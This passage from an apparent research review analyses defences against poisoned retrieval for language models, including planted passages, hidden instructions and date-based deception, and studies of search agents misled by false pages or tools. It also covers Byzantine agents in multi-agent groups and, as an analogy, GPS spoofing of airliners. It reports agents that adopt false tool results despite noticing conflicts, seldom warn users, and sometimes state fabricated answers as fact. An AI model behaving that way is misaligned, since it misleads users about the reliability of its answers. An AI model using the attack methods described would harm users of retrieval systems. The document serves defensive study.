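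For a clean majority, η can be at most 29% when k = 2. The top three passages have 27% of the weight, so all three can be false, but the top four have 35%, which is over the limit. The bottom 20 passages together have less than 4%.

In the test where the sampling method kept "decent performance" with up to 40% of passages corrupted, the attack replaced only the lowest-ranked passages, which together had less than 4% of the weight. The equivalent test with ten passages and no sampling is more informative because the false passages count fully. With four of the ten passages false, ReliabilityRAG correctly answered about 52% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news, compared with 26% for RobustRAG.

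The weights help the attacker when the false passage is ranked first. With Mistral-7B on the same dataset, one false passage produced the attacker's answer about 1% of the time at position 50 of 50 and about 22% of the time at position 1. RobustRAG did better at position 1. PROSAC has the same weakness with image matches.

The experiments also do not test how hard it is for an attacker to get a false passage ranked highly, because Shen and colleagues chose each false passage's position themselves. They did not use the search engine's own order either. Google's results page gave them truncated snippets, so they re-ranked these with a language model that judges relevance to the question. PoisonedRAG passages are written to maximize relevance, while a search engine can also consider a site's reputation.

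### A majority of subsets or one clean subset

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, also form groups of passages but compare them by position in a vector space instead of by their answers:

1. Turn each of the n passages into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. List every subset of k passages, and join the vectors in each subset end to end, so that each subset becomes one point.
3. For each point, find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of all the points.
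4. Select the subset with the smallest such radius.
5. Average the vectors of its passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and pass the result to the model.

The method relies on a majority of subsets being free of false passages. With b false passages among n, the condition is

$$\binom{n-b}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

One false passage contaminates every subset that contains it, so a majority of honest passages does not guarantee a majority of clean subsets. With eight passages and subsets of three, one false passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, and two leave only 20. With many passages and subsets of size k, most subsets are clean only if the share of false passages stays below 1 − 2<sup>−1/k</sup>, which is 50% for single passages, 29% for pairs and 21% for triples. ReliabilityRAG's sampling method has the same limit on the weight of false passages when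 it needs a clean majority.

RANSAC, by contrast, needs only one clean sample. The table compares the two approaches for subsets of three passages drawn from eight, and gives the number of random draws needed to include a clean subset with probability 0.99.

| False passages | Clean subsets out of 56 | Clean majority? | Draws to find one clean subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35 | yes | 5 |
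| 2 | 20 | no | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | no | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 63 |
| 5 | 1 | no | 256 |

In the last two rows, trying all 56 subsets is quicker than drawing at random. For two false passages, the usual approximation w<sup>k</sup> would give nine draws instead of 11, the error that Schönberger and colleagues describe.

Finding a clean subset is therefore possible even when most passages are false, but the program must then identify it as clean. ROBOSAC can do so because a vehicle compares each group's result with its own view of the road. A language model's closest equivalent to that view is what it learned in training. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, two defences that several of these papers use for comparison, check passages against this knowledge. The check is least useful when the model did not learn the answer in training, which is a main reason for retrieving documents. A model's judgement is also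 not a trusted reference if the attacker can influence it. In Shen and colleagues' tests with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one passage with a hidden instruction cut AstuteRAG's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 66% to 3%.

PRA-RAG relies on a majority instead of a reference, but its guarantee is weaker than the word "robust" suggests. If a ball of radius R around the clean output still contains the vectors of most subsets after any permitted corruption, then corruption moves the output vector by at most 2R. This bound doesn't limit how much the answer changes, because passages that contradict each other can have similar vectors.

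A clean majority does not guarantee that the selected subset is clean, either. With one false passage among eight, 21 of the 56 subsets are contaminated. The ball must contain 29 subsets, so at least eight of them are clean, but the one at its centre may still be contaminated. Tan and colleagues say in their threat model that they do not assume strict separation between clean and false passages, but they later assume separability to argue that the centre is anchored to a clean subset.

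In its headline result, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time and the right answer 71% of the time on MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions, when 20% of the retrieved passages were false. Whether the theorem covers such a case depends on k, the number of passages in each group. With two false passages among ten, 28 of the 45 pairs contain no false passage, which is a majority, but only 56 of the 120 triples do. PRA-RAG is designed to counter false statements and is not claimed to stop hidden instructions.

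### Outliers among hidden states

RAGSentinel, the defence by Quan and colleagues, looks for false passages in the internal activity of a second model, the encoder, that the attacker cannot access:

1. Give the encoder the question alone and record its hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by the last word. Repeat this with the question and each passage, and subtract the first state to get the shift that each passage causes.
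2. Keep the dimensions that respond most, shorten unusually large shifts, and subtract the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic that all the passages share.
3. Compute the geometric median of the results. Score each passage by its angle from that median and from its nearest neighbours.
4. Discard passages whose score exceeds a threshold computed from all the scores. Of the rest, give the model the best-scoring ones, at most half of n.

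With one false passage among ten, this defence reduced the share of questions that received the attacker's answer to between 3% and 11% across three models, three datasets and three kinds of attack. It usually beat the other defences on this measure, but not on the share of correct answers. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B under PoisonedRAG, it answered 63% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 4%. The corresponding figures were 70% and 10% for AstuteRAG, and 69% and 11% for RobustRAG. The defence discards at least half the passages, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

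By the theorem, RAGSentinel passes on only honest passages if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are false and several other conditions hold. Honest passages must cause similar shifts, and every false passage must cause a shift in a clearly different direction from every honest one. The centre of the honest shifts must also be far enough from zero. Because the method subtracts the average shift, that centre can be far from zero only if the false passages' shifts are much farther out on the other side. If one of ten passages is false, its shift must then be at least 12.5 times as far from the honest centre as the two most different honest shifts are from each other.

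Real passages do not seem to meet these conditions often. The table shows results under PoisonedRAG, averaged over the three datasets. Most passages are uncorrupted in every row, yet the attacker's share of answers rises steadily.

| False passages among ten | Right answers | Attacker's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 4 | 44% | 36% |

Quan and colleagues give a bolder explanation of why the method works, writing that a false claim leaves a geometric trace in the encoder's hidden states that an attacker cannot erase by changing the text. But in a remark on their separation assumption, they say they do not claim that every factually wrong document must be separated. The theorem assumes the separation and does not derive it from the passages being false.

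Their own results fit a simpler explanation, that the score measures how much a passage differs from the others. If falsehood left a trace of its own, a false passage should be about as easy to detect in a group of four as alone. One of their case studies concerns the age at which Americans can withdraw retirement savings without a penalty. Two honest pages that listed only questions scored 1.95 and 1.92, worse than one of the false passages, at 1.84. In another, about a television episode, the best score of all went to an irrelevant video about teenage romance. (The case studies also report scores of up to 3.96, although the published formula cannot produce a score above 2.)

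Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the defence works. For each question, the attacker generated 50 candidate passages and picked the one most likely to evade a particular step, such as the comparison with the geometric median. The paper describes the defender's encoder as unknown to the attacker, but the attacker simulated the defence with BGE-M3, the defence's default encoder, which makes the test harder for the defence than the description suggests. The attacks still produced the attacker's answer at most 11% of the time.

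This is good evidence of robustness against an attacker who selects one passage from a fixed set, but it does not cover one who repeatedly adjusts the text to lower its score, or who plants several passages that support one another. The paper also claims that RAGSentinel had the strongest defence in every adaptive test, but on MS MARCO, RobustRAG allowed only 3% to 4% of the attacker's answers, compared with 7% to 11% for RAGSentinel.

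### When true passages are few, silent or dated

All four defences favour answers that several passages share, and their theorems assume that honest passages agree. Search results rarely agree that much. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, the correct answer appeared word for word in 26% of the passages they retrieved from Google for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA.

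Most honest passages may therefore not contain the answer. When ReliabilityRAG drops these, false passages need to outnumber only the honest ones that remain. If a is the share of honest passages that support the right answer, false passages win when their share of all passages exceeds a/(1 + a), the formula given earlier. This threshold is 21%, 24% and 16% for the three datasets, so two or three agreeing false passages among ten would be enough on average. These figures are rough, because a passage can support an answer without quoting it exactly. Three passages from three websites may also come from one person, since the Sybil result implies that one author can publish under many names.

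For their tests with several false passages, Shen and colleagues replaced every passage that lacked the answer with a rephrased copy of one that contained it, so that all the honest passages gave the same answer. They explain this choice, which isolates the effect of the attack. But the 52% accuracy with four false passages among ten therefore depends on the other six giving the right answer, whereas in ordinary search results often only one or two would.

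Silent passages cause a different problem for RAGSentinel, which does not drop them before computing its median. If most passages are silent and similar, the few that answer the question may look like outliers, whether or not they are true. The two pages of retirement questions probably scored badly because most of the other honest passages gave an age. If most passages had been like those two, the ones that gave an age might have scored badly instead.

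A system could decline to answer when few passages agree. This would stop many wrong answers, but it would also let an attacker easily block right ones. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which a single planted document made a system refuse to answer a chosen question. A model that can search further has other options, which experiments on tool-using agents examine.

Outdated passages can make these defences fail even without an attack. If a company replaced its chief executive yesterday, nine of ten retrieved pages may still name the previous one, and a consensus method would discard the one page that is up to date. None of the four algorithms uses publication dates, although ReliabilityRAG's weights could include them.

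An attacker can also use dates to explain why a planted passage disagrees with the rest. CorruptRAG, another attack that Tan and colleagues describe, presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest information. A system that always followed the newest passage would accept the false answer. Following the majority would prevent this, but would also reject a genuine correction. Distinguishing a planted passage from a genuine correction requires evidence from outside the retrieved set, such as the company's own website. Public search systems face the same problem with pages that anyone can publish.

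## Experiments on tool-using models and groups of agents

The defences in the previous section choose among passages that a search has already returned. A language model that uses tools, usually called an agent, can look for more evidence. It decides what to search for, which program to run and when to stop, so it could in principle keep searching and find the correct answer even when most of the passages first returned support a false one. A group of agents can also check one another's answers.

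### Voting over one false result

A common way to make a model more reliable, called self-consistency, is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The runs differ because the model's word choice is partly random. Self-consistency removes errors that occur in a minority of runs, but not an error that most runs share, for example because they all received the same false tool result.

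If a false result gives each run a 0.6 chance of the same wrong answer and a 0.4 chance of the right one, the majority is wrong with probability 0.68 for five runs and 0.85 for 25. Drawing more samples makes a wrong majority more likely, as with the two circles.

A vote can look useful even so, if the tool is usually right. Say it is wrong on 10% of questions, with the effect just described, and each run independently errs 5% of the time on the rest. A single run is wrong on 10.5% of questions and a majority of five on 6.9%, because the vote removes nearly all the scattered errors. A majority of 25 is wrong on 8.5%, and the figure climbs towards 10% as more runs vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. If S stands for everything the runs have in common, and p(S) is the chance that one run is right given S, then

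$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\!\left(p(S) < \tfrac12\right)$$

where N is here the number of runs. The calculation assumes that the chance of 0.6 applies to each question separately. If the model instead always accepts the false result on 60% of questions and never on the others, voting changes nothing.

The closest experiments did not include planted false evidence, so they only suggest how voting would behave when a tool returns a false result. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, giving confident answers more weight never reliably beat a plain vote.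 *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that, for small models, voting over 64 samples has lower expected accuracy than a single sample on most hard science problems.

Polling different models makes the errors less dependent, but perhaps not by much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

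### Planted pages that agree

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added false pages to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and let agents search it. Each of the 1,114 questions required facts from more than one article, and the passage that stated the answer stayed in the collection. The false pages paraphrased one short, unsupported claim that gave a wrong answer. An agent could make up to four searches, each returning three passages.

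The experiments used three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and Search-R1, a version of the smallest one that its developers had trained to search. One planted page overturned 29–48% of the answers that an agent had got right on the clean collection. Eight pages overturned 58–66%, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. These percentages apply only to the 17–26% of questions that the agents answered correctly on the clean collection. Eight false pages cut accuracy across all questions to 5–9%. Eight pages with the same wording but the right answer raised it to 48–57%, so the agents followed repeated claims whether they were true or false.

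Planted pages misled the agents more when they agreed with each other, mainly because they kept the true passage out of the search results. Four searches return at most 12 passages, and eight copies can take up most of them. The table separates the runs that found the true passage from those that did not. The second agent is Qwen2.5-7B after training that rewards only correct answers.

| Agent | Planted pages | Found the true passage | Gave planted answer, passage found | Gave planted answer, passage not found |
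| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 53% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 20% | 31% | 70% |
| Same, after training | 1 | 72% | 27% | 57% |
| Same, after training | 8 | 31% | 34% | 82% |

Yang, Zeng and Li conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. That seems too favorable, since about three in ten of these answers still switched to the planted one even when the agent had the true passage. The comparison also does not control for difficulty, and the questions on which an agent finds the true passage despite eight copies may be easier. But the drop in the third column is large, and a filter that works only on retrieved passages cannot recover one the agent never retrieved.

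Few agents looked for a second source. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean collection and 1.91 with eight false pages, because it stopped once a passage stated an answer. The paper attributes this to the usual training reward, which is zero for both a wrong answer and declining to answer, so guessing never scores lower than declining. When the researchers deleted the true passage, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of the time before training with this reward and 3–14% of the time afterwards.

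Their own reward is 1 for a right answer backed by the true passage, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer. If an agent has found the passage and has a chance p of being right, answering has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or one half for λ = 1. Before applying this reward, they trained the agents on example searches that continued past the planted pages. After both stages of training, eight planted copies overturned 29–31% of the agents' correct answers, 30 to 44 percentage points less than for other trained search agents built on the same model. The new agents still found the true passage in only 26–27% of runs, so part of the gain presumably comes from declining to answer.

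Stronger models are vulnerable too. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a research agent built on GPT-5.4 scored 81.7% on a clean document collection and 15.7% when the collection also contained misleading documents. A second agent built on the same model fell from 70.0% to 22.0%. Every run that ended in the planted answer had retrieved both true and false evidence, but only ten had retrieved every document needed to derive the right answer. An agent that finds some true evidence can therefore still fail when the right answer takes several steps to work out and a misleading document states a false one directly.

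Source names can matter as much as the number of copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked language models whether to accept news claims. Llama 3.2 never accepted a claim from a single report or from three copies credited to one outlet, but it accepted 71% when the three copies were credited to three different outlets. The rates for phi4 under the same three conditions were 21%, 62% and 90%. A note that all three copies came from one source barely changed either model's answers, while Gemini Pro, given the same note, rejected every claim, including true ones. Even with the note, none of these models treated the three copies as one report. An attacker can invent outlet names as easily as any other false identity.

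### Tools that return false results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output that 14 models received from three kinds of tool. In web search results, they replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, such as the name of a former chancellor instead of the current one. In document summaries written by a second model, they replaced one main claim. In the output of a tool that runs code, they multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. The last column covers only items that the model could answer correctly without the tool.

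| Tool | False result adopted, average | Lowest and highest model | Adopted despite knowing the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 68.0% | 41.1%, 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 22.5%, 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 4.9%, 60.4% | 33.5% |

The last column is the fairer measure, because tools exist to supply what a model does not know. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) acknowledges that in its own tests, Claude Opus 5 had no independent evidence that the planted record was false, so repeating it could be competent work. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the false search results, and 33–40% on questions they could answer unaided.

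Agents often detected that something was wrong. Most called the code tool more often when its results were false. When Qwen3-235B adopted a false result from that tool, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and included the correct value 64% of the time. Yet across search and code, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted a false result warned the user.

Calling the same tool again is a poor check. The false search answer was fixed for each question, so another search would tend to return it again. Telling six models to verify conflicting results lowered their adoption of false results from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code. The code tool was easier to catch because it altered every number it printed. An agent could have tested it with 1 + 1, using the known answer as a trusted reference.

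The obvious defence is to ask a second, independent tool for the same fact, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Yang, Song and colleagues set tasks that needed two tools, but the agent used one to look up a fact and the other to calculate with it, so neither tool could check the other. When both returned false results, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

Tools can also mislead without an attacker. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into file, database and web tools over 2,100 runs with four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. This happened up to 38% of the time when tools returned partial data, but agents usually admitted failure when a tool refused a request outright. A monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' structured output and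 told the agent what to correct cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) shows that agents that benefit from accurate tools can do worse than an agent with no tool feedback when the feedback is persistently misleading.

### How many Byzantine participants a group can tolerate

When several agents must reach one decision, some may be Byzantine, meaning they can send any message, including different messages to different peers. Leslie Lamport and colleagues proved that, without signed messages, a group of n participants can guarantee agreement despite f Byzantine members only if n > 3f. For example, four participants can tolerate one Byzantine member, and seven can tolerate two.

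To see why, suppose there are three participants, and A sends a value to B and C. B and C must settle on the same value, and on A's value if A is honest. B receives 1 from A, but C claims that A sent 0. B cannot tell whether C is lying or A sent different values, so it has to choose 1 in case A is honest. By the same reasoning, C has to choose 0 if it received 0 from A and B reports 1. If A did send different values, B and C are both honest and still disagree. Signatures would remove the ambiguity because C could not forge a message from A.

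The theorem concerns whether participants agree, not whether the value they agree on is true. It also assumes that participants learn about the value only from one another. That assumption fails for a question such as whether 91 equals 7 × 13, because an honest participant can do the multiplication and ignore the others, however many of them are lying.

### An arbitrary number and an arithmetic problem

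Two studies of language-model agents seem to contradict each other. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that a single Byzantine agent destroys a group's ability to agree. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of seven can tolerate six Byzantine agents.

In the first study, each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended on the same number, one of them had started with it, and two thirds of all agents voted to stop within 50 rounds. With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs, or 59.1% when its instructions mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present. Every run would have succeeded if the agents had simply adopted the lowest number proposed, so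 these failures reflect how the models coordinate and not the classical limit.

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Groups rarely settled on a false value and mostly ran out of time, partly because of the voting rule. With four Byzantine agents among 12, stopping takes eight votes, so one hesitant honest agent can block it if the Byzantine agents refuse to vote. The test was milder than the classical one in that the Byzantine agents could not send different messages to different peers.

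The second study used ten arithmetic problems chosen because strong models solved them and weak ones often did not. Its six "malicious" agents were instances of a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, trying to answer correctly alongside one GPT-4o-mini agent. Before the agents exchanged any messages, most of their answers were already right (44 to 50 of 70, depending on how the agents were connected). The GPT-4o-mini agent gave at most ten of those right answers, so the "malicious" agents were right at least 57% of the time.

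A further test in the same paper gives stronger evidence. Seven agents answered ten problems, and at the start only the honest agent's answers were right, 10 out of 70. The group's final answer was right on all ten problems. The method trained a classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer was correct, and the group adopted the answer with the highest predicted confidence. All seven agents ended up right when all were connected, and three did in a chain, as one would expect if the honest agent's answer spread only to its direct neighbours. The classifier acted as a trusted reference because the malicious agents let it read their hidden states truthfully, which a real attacker need not do.

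One plausible reason for the different results is that agents can work out a sum independently but not an arbitrary number. But the experiments do not isolate this factor, because they also differ in whether the Byzantine agents tried to do harm and whether success required unanimity or one correct group answer. On safety questions, where answers are harder to verify, the second study's groups were right between 10% and 90% of the time, compared with 70–90% on arithmetic. That fits the explanation, but the agents' initial answers were also much worse on the safety questions.

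### Scoring other agents' answers

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, present DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents answer and others evaluate the answers. Each evaluator gives every answer five marks from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' lists of marks, and it returns the answer with the highest resulting score.

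On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting rules. The comparison is weak because Jo and Park did not run the systems that use those rules, but assumed they would accept the answer ranked a third or halfway down the list. The result therefore mainly shows that top-ranked answers were correct more often than mid-ranked ones.

A separate test on one question used eight honest evaluators and a growing number of false ones, which gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to the rest. The system chose an honest answer with up to six false evaluators but chose the planted answer with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. A breakdown point of one half limits how far a minority of false evaluators can move a score, but it does not keep the scores in the right order. The false evaluators all pull the geometric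 median in the same direction, while the pulls of honest evaluators who disagree on several criteria partly cancel out.

Taking the ordinary median of each answer's total marks is simpler and might have worked better here. With seven false evaluators among 15, the median for an honest answer is the lowest total mark any honest evaluator gave it, and the median for the planted answer is the highest total mark any honest evaluator gave it. Calculated from the published marks, the medians are 66 for each of the two best answers, both correct, and 39 for the planted one.

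In other systems, each agent reports how confident it is. In one version of Zheng and colleagues' method, the answer with the highest average confidence wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. If six agents give the right answer with confidence 0.9 and a seventh gives a false answer with confidence 1.0, the false answer wins. A single dishonest agent can do this in a group of any size, just as a single bad observation can move a mean.

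Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have the receiver do the scoring instead:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores them itself, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. Of the neighbours that score below its own answer, it discards the lowest, up to a preset number F.
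4. It revises its answer after reading the rest, and repeats the process for six rounds.

They compared the two approaches in fully connected groups of seven, with F = 3. The adversarial agents replayed a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The group's answer is a majority vote of all seven agents after the last round. The last column shows the accuracy of the individual strong agents before and after the exchange.

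| Test | Adversarial agents | Group right, claimed confidence | Group right, receiver's scores | Strong agents, receiver's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 100 problems | 1 | 43% | 80% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 1 | 17% | 83% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 0% | 77% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 10% | 93% | 100% → 93% |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The strong agents in the last row ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Three adversaries among seven agents is more than the classical bound allows, so the result supports the idea that checkable answers help. However, the other four agents were honest, so the experiment did not test a false majority.

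Receiver-side scoring limited the damage in these tests, but the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. Exchange between agents helped more with small open models on a larger set of 500 problems, where the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the group reached 74%.

The paper also states that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. This holds when the filtering agent is itself reliable. But an agent that scores its own answer 0.2 discards only answers it scores below 0.2, so it keeps a false answer scored 0.3 even if every reliable neighbour's answer scores 0.9.

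Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which did not tailor its answers to the receivers' scoring. Honest agents that run the same model are likely to share blind spots, so a false answer written to get a high score from one of them could get one from all of them.

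## What deployed systems show

Operators of deployed systems, unlike experimenters, have to work out which observations are false. Civil aviation has faced this problem on a large scale since September 2023, when airliners began receiving counterfeit satellite signals near conflict zones.

Satellite navigation is vulnerable to two forms of interference: jamming, which drowns out the genuine signals so that the receiver loses its position, and spoofing, which supplies imitations so that the receiver calculates a wrong position. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reprints a warning from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the effects of spoofing can be delayed and can continue after the false signals stop.

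### One transmitter in place of every satellite

A GPS receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the delay into a distance. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. For satellite i,

$$d_i = \lVert x_i - p \rVert + b$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the measured distance, x<sub>i</sub> is the satellite's position according to its own broadcast, p is the receiver's position and b is the clock error expressed as a distance. The three coordinates of p and the clock error make four unknowns, so k = 4. Any further satellites allow a check.

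Satellite navigation receivers check whether their signals are consistent using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which traditionally looks for a single faulty satellite. With ten satellites in view, the receiver calculates ten positions, each from a different set of nine satellites. If one position fits its nine signals much better than the others fit theirs, the satellite left out of that calculation is the faulty one. Allowing for up to four faulty satellites would require calculating 385 positions instead of ten.

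More alternatives would not help if every signal were forged. If the forged signals all give the distances that would be correct for one false position and one false clock error, those two values satisfy every equation, and all 385 alternatives give the same wrong answer. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) states that RAIM was never designed for spoofing and cannot detect this case. RAIM can detect a spoofer who affects only one or a few signals while the receiver still tracks many genuine ones. That is presumably why FAA (2016) slides on GPS interference already described RAIM as "only partially effective against GPS spoofing".

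One ground transmitter can imitate all the satellites a receiver would normally detect, much as one participant in Douceur's model can present many identities. Attackers often jam the genuine signals first, so the receiver detects only counterfeit ones and has no true observations left, not even a minority. Planted web pages similarly deprived search agents of the true passage by pushing it out of the results.

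The transmitters mostly belong to military units that want to confuse drones or guided weapons. OPSGROUP found no example of a deliberate attack on a civilian aircraft, and airliners seem to receive the signals only because they fly within range. In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea from which Russian forces had been spoofing ships. Data from two companies then showed a significant drop in spoofing in the area, which supports this account. In *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, a paper for the International Air Transport Association (IATA), Moore (2026) still names military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference.

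### Checks that use the false position

Besides GPS, an airliner can find its position using radio beacons on the ground, which give distances and directions, and an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's motion from its last known position. A flight management computer combines these sources with GPS. In principle, the other sources should expose a false GPS position, but some of them depend on GPS.

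In newer designs, the computer gives priority to the source that reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report high accuracy because its signals agree closely with one another. The computer also stores beacon locations in a database, so once it accepts a false GPS position, it may reject real beacons nearby as too far away. Apollo's filter rejected correct lidar readings in the same way.

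Inertial systems are a better check if they don't rely on GPS. Many built since about 2010 are hybrids that use GPS to correct their drift, so spoofing can contaminate their main output. When the GPS and hybrid inertial positions agree, both may be based on the same false signal. The hybrids also calculate a purely inertial position, which drifts but is immune to spoofing.

Ground proximity warnings show how easy it is to overlook a system's dependence on GPS. In its slides, the FAA listed these warnings among the systems that would reduce the danger from spoofing, but it also cautioned that operators might not know everything on board that relied on GPS. By 2024, OPSGROUP considered the degraded warnings its greatest safety concern. The basic version measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, which spoofing does not affect. The enhanced version compares the aircraft's position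 with a terrain database and takes its altitude from GPS, so a false altitude can trigger a warning much later in the flight.

CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, describes one such warning. In April 2024, an aircraft received a proximity warning while turning to land from 1,800 feet in clear weather. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing there stopped at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above them, and they landed safely on the next attempt. The crew had only seconds to decide, and their response was reasonable if the warning was true.

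CANSO warns of the opposite danger, that crews may come to ignore genuine warnings after repeated false ones. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), a pilot says that crews sometimes switch off the terrain alarm to silence it. If the next warning would have been correct, they lose that observation too.

### A receiver that only seems to recover

False data can stay in a receiver's memory after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit with a time stamp, and the receiver stores this information until it expires. OPSGROUP sets out how this can cause trouble hours later:

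1. The receiver loses the real satellites and stores false orbits for a different set of satellites, with time stamps a few hours in the future.
2. The aircraft leaves the area. The receiver picks up the real satellites overhead, and its position and time look correct again.
3. An hour or more later, satellites from the other set rise above the horizon. Their signals are genuine, but the receiver keeps the false orbits because their time stamps make them look newer than the real ones.
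4. The receiver now uses a wrong x<sub>i</sub> for each of these satellites. RAIM can discard the first one, but as more rise and the earlier satellites set, most of the observations become wrong.

In the last step, the errors are no longer consistent with each other because the genuine delays do not match the false orbits. The calculated position therefore jumps about instead of settling on one false location. This makes the fault easier to notice, but too few good satellites remain for RAIM to repair it.

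OPSGROUP thinks this may have happened on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft encountered spoofing early on, and its broadcast position was erratic for the rest of the journey. The track had jagged jumps and resets, whereas a drifting inertial system would have produced a smooth error. The explanation fits the track, but OPSGROUP inferred it from the broadcast positions and does not cite an examination of the receiver.

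There is stronger evidence that recovery is often slow. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) found, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases, though it does not give the share. OPSGROUP's remedy is a complete restart, which wipes the receiver's memory, because an ordinary restart keeps the stored orbits. Some receivers had to go back to the manufacturer.

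### What exposes a false position

According to CANSO, neither aircraft electronics nor air traffic control systems automatically detect spoofed satellite navigation signals, so people usually have to notice them. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA tells pilots to look for time shifts, disagreements between position readings and false terrain warnings. In an example from OPSGROUP, the display of an Airbus A320 cruising over Iraq showed a GPS ground speed of zero, although the flight management position was still correct.

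Many of the false positions are easy to spot on a map. Until late August 2024, receivers on aircraft near Cyprus mostly showed them at Beirut airport, and then the false location changed to Amman. Over the Black Sea, the usual false location was Simferopol airport in Crimea. If the spoofers were targeting drones, they had no reason to hide such large errors from pilots.

The record therefore shows how crews cope with large errors that weren't aimed at them. It provides much less evidence about a spoofer who shifts the reported position slowly and keeps it plausible, as the attacker in the FusionRipper experiments did. OPSGROUP has seen false positions that follow realistic paths, and OPSGROUP and CANSO both warn that a spoofed aircraft can drift off its route without the crew noticing at first.

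### Cross-checks and authentication

IATA advises crews to compare the GPS position with references that the false signals cannot reach, such as ground beacons, the inertial system and the view outside, and to confirm their location with air traffic control before they try to fix the fault. A controller with radar can measure where the aircraft is without relying on its GPS. But many aircraft also report their position by ADS-B, an automatic broadcast that takes its position only from GPS, so a controller who depends on those broadcasts may see the same false position as the crew.

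Each of these references has its own limits:

- Inertial systems drift, so the comparison needs a tolerance that grows during the flight. If the system may be ten kilometres off after several hours, it cannot expose a false position eight kilometres from the true one.
- Ground beacons are often too sparse to replace GPS completely. CANSO reports that countries disagree about how many to keep. Some want just enough for aircraft to reach an airport and land, while others want normal service to continue.
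- Radar does not cover the oceans. If spoofing also corrupts the aircraft's clock, controllers may lose the automatic position reports and text messages they use there, and have to work by voice radio.

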